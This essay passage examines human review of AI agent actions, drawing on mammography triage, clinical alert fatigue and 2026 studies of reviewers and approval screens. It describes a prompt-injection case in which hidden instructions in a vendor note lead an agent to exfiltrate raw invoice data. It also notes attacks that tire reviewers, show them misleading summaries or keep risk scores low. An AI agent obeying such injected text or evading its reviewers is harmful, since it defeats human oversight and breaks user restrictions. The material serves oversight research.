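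Radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers, with no increase in the rate of false alarms. The 12% fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, the limit its designers had set in advance.

At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial doesn't show that software can safely clear cases by itself. It also doesn't separate the effect of allocating readings by risk from the effect of marking suspicious areas, so a company that copied only the risk scores might save time without catching more.

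CoDoC, a research system from Google, would let the AI decide some cases without a clinician. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain that it learns from the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease in each past case. It then estimates at which confidence scores the AI is more accurate than clinicians. In their illustration, CoDoC accepts the AI's answer when the score is very low or very high and defers to a clinician in between. This is the rule from the theory of learning to defer, except that the expert's accuracy is measured rather than assumed. A few hundred cases are usually enough to train CoDoC.

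On a large set of past British mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing any cancers that the usual process had caught. In simulations, it cut the number of cases that clinicians had to read by two-thirds. But the clinicians in these records had read their cases without CoDoC choosing them. Clinicians who saw only the doubtful third might become slower or less accurate, and no study of past records can measure that.

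### Why doctors dismiss alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates between 46% and 96%. Depending on the study, expert reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of these overrides appropriate. A high override rate, like a 97% approval rate, can therefore mean that people are careless or that the system warns them too often.

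Irrelevant alerts are sometimes the main problem. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that only 28 of 382 reviewed alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, though the researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often dismissed. In other cases, doctors ignored warnings that mattered. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which covers drugs that can be unsafe for people with weak kidneys, reviewers judged only 29% of the sampled overrides appropriate. Prescribers who received at most 20 of these alerts over three years overrode an average of 70% of them, while those who received more overrode 90.5%.

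*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations of alert fatigue using records from 112 primary-care clinicians. The first is overload, which predicts that clinicians will accept fewer alerts when many arrive together or most are uninformative. The second is desensitization, which predicts that clinicians will respond well to a new alert at first, then less well over the following months.

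The results favored overload as the explanation. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that a clinician would accept a given reminder. At that rate, an acceptance rate of 30% would fall to 21% with one more reminder and about 15% with two. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. Clinicians who got many reminders may have differed in other ways, so these figures don't prove that removing reminders would restore attention.

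### What carries over to agents

The findings about repetition probably do apply to coding agents. An agent that asks ten times about the same harmless test command creates the same kind of overload, so removing the repeats should help, but it matters how they are removed. Among active command-line users of Claude Code, 43% have broad rules of the kind that auto mode suspends, such as one that allows every Python command, harmless or not.

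Mammography also shows that people can find rare dangers in routine work. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the women screened had cancer, yet radiologists using the standard method caught 74% of the cases. The rarity of dangerous commands therefore can't by itself explain why Anthropic's testers caught only 14%. Radiologists have years of training and their whole task is finding cancer, whereas an approval prompt interrupts someone who is trying to finish something else. Giving reviewers no other job during a shift would make agent oversight more like radiology, at the staffing cost already described for review queues.

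The accuracy figures don't carry over to reviewing agent actions. Screeners answer one question about one kind of image, and biopsies and two years of follow-up eventually reveal most of the correct answers. CoDoC needs those answers to learn when to defer, and a company has no equivalent for actions it blocked. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, separates perceptual tasks from open-ended reasoning and finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, which are both perceptual. Deciding whether an agent should restructure a customer database is closer to open-ended reasoning.

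Reviewing an agent's actions also differs from looking for tumors on a scan because an attacker may try to deceive the reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work at Google DeepMind in which researchers anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers with prompts or show them harmless-looking summaries. Attackers may also learn to keep an action's risk score low, so a score that worked well last month may no longer be reliable.

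### Reviewers who know less than the agent

Professional mammogram readers are all experts, but as agents improve, more of the people reviewing their work will be unable to do it themselves. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 programmers who each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

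Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these figures are rough. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that knowing the subject helps a reviewer more than knowing the tool.

Reviewers' confidence ratings wouldn't have exposed the failures, since participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed a hidden defect. Time was a better sign. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. These times include working with the agent as well as checking its code, but if each deferred action took 10.8 minutes to review, the review team of 25 would have to grow to 90.

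A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only 18 people contributed to this comparison, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the gain. Adding cases with known outcomes to the review queue could give reviewers such feedback regularly.

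Even the advanced programmers left 43% of the hidden defects in place. The guarantees for agents that ask for help assume a mentor whose answers are safe, and these reviewers were much less reliable than that. Their task was also easier than many that agents may soon bring to human reviewers. The researchers had planted the defects, and a competent programmer could find each one by reading a short function. Someone deciding whether to approve a new laboratory procedure or a change to a power grid may have no test to run and no correct answer to compare it with.

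### Giving reviewers better evidence

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines actions that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name in this request all look fine.

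They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer judged six acceptable and six unacceptable requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unacceptable requests approved | Acceptable requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
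| The same facts, organized around the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last version stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor, but left the reviewer to decide whether this broke the user's restriction. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Better organization also seemed to help, but after statistical adjustment, the difference between the last two versions could be chance. When requests were unacceptable because of a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers wrongly approved 7 of 30 with each of these versions.

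The better screen makes agents less useful in a way the test's accuracy figures don't show, because half of the test requests were unacceptable. If only 1 request in 1,000 were unacceptable and reviewers behaved as they did in the test, switching from the short description to the best screen would stop about three more unacceptable actions per 10,000 requests. It would also stop about 580 more acceptable actions and take 47 more hours of reviewers' time. The drop in approvals of acceptable requests was small enough to be due to chance, so the 580 figure could be much lower. Reviewers who rarely saw an unacceptable request would also probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds.

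Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new way of displaying the steps of an agent that operates a computer in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. Faster review would shorten the queue of actions awaiting approval, but extra confidence is dangerous if it leads people to skip a second check.

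The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment always saw a correct statement of the result. In real use, software has to produce that statement, and their monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test. If reviewers refused 76% of the violations it reported, as they did in the experiment, the monitor and reviewers together would stop about 68% of violations, plus any that reviewers noticed unaided. When the monitor instead blocked actions automatically, it cut the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of acceptable work. The tests of review and automatic blocking used different measures, but they suggest that blocking an action may prevent more harm than asking someone to approve it when the rule is clear enough for software to check.

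Some decisions have no such rule. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though its testers refused so few dangerous commands. That advice can be sound, because an engineer who spends an hour reviewing one database change is doing a different task from a tester answering a fiftieth prompt. Neither Anthropic's experiment nor its session data measures how often that engineer would catch a mistake.
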